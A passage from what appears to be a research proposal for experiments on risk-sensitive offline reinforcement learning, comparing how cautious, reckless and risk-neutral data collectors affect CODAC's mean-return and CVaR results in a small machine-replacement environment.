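That makes 720 training runs, or 1,440 when each is repeated with all rewards set to zero. Each run takes little compute in an environment with ten states. CODAC is a convenient learner because its objective can change while the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The method in *Model Risk-sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Woo, 2025) would be another candidate. Yoo and Woo argue that small errors in the estimated return can cause large errors in the estimated risk, and that distribution shift makes this worse. A cautious collector's small log creates that kind of shift.

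Each trained policy should then run for at least 1,000 episodes, and the results should include its mean return and CVaR. If CODAC's CVaR version beats its mean version only on logs from the reckless collector, then learning to avoid a harm requires records of it. If every learner has a good CVaR on the cautious logs, even those trained with zero rewards, the safety comes from the collector. If the gaps close with 10,000 steps only when the collector takes random actions, more data from cautious operators is unlikely to help.

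Some of the logs should also come from a risk-neutral collector that performs as poorly on average as the cautious one, such as a policy that replaces the machine at random more often. Comparing the two would show how much of a drop in score comes from the collector's caution and how much from its poorer average performance.

Even a careful version of this experiment would simplify how caution works. An expectile collector applies the same expectile level in every state, while doctors are more cautious with some patients than with others. A hospital ward's records also combine the decisions of doctors with different temperaments. Researchers could imitate this mix by combining data from collectors with expectile levels of 0.1 and 0.9 in one log. The log would cover the machine's late states and its early replacements, but it would still contain few replacements in state 7, where the neutral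 collector replaces the machine.
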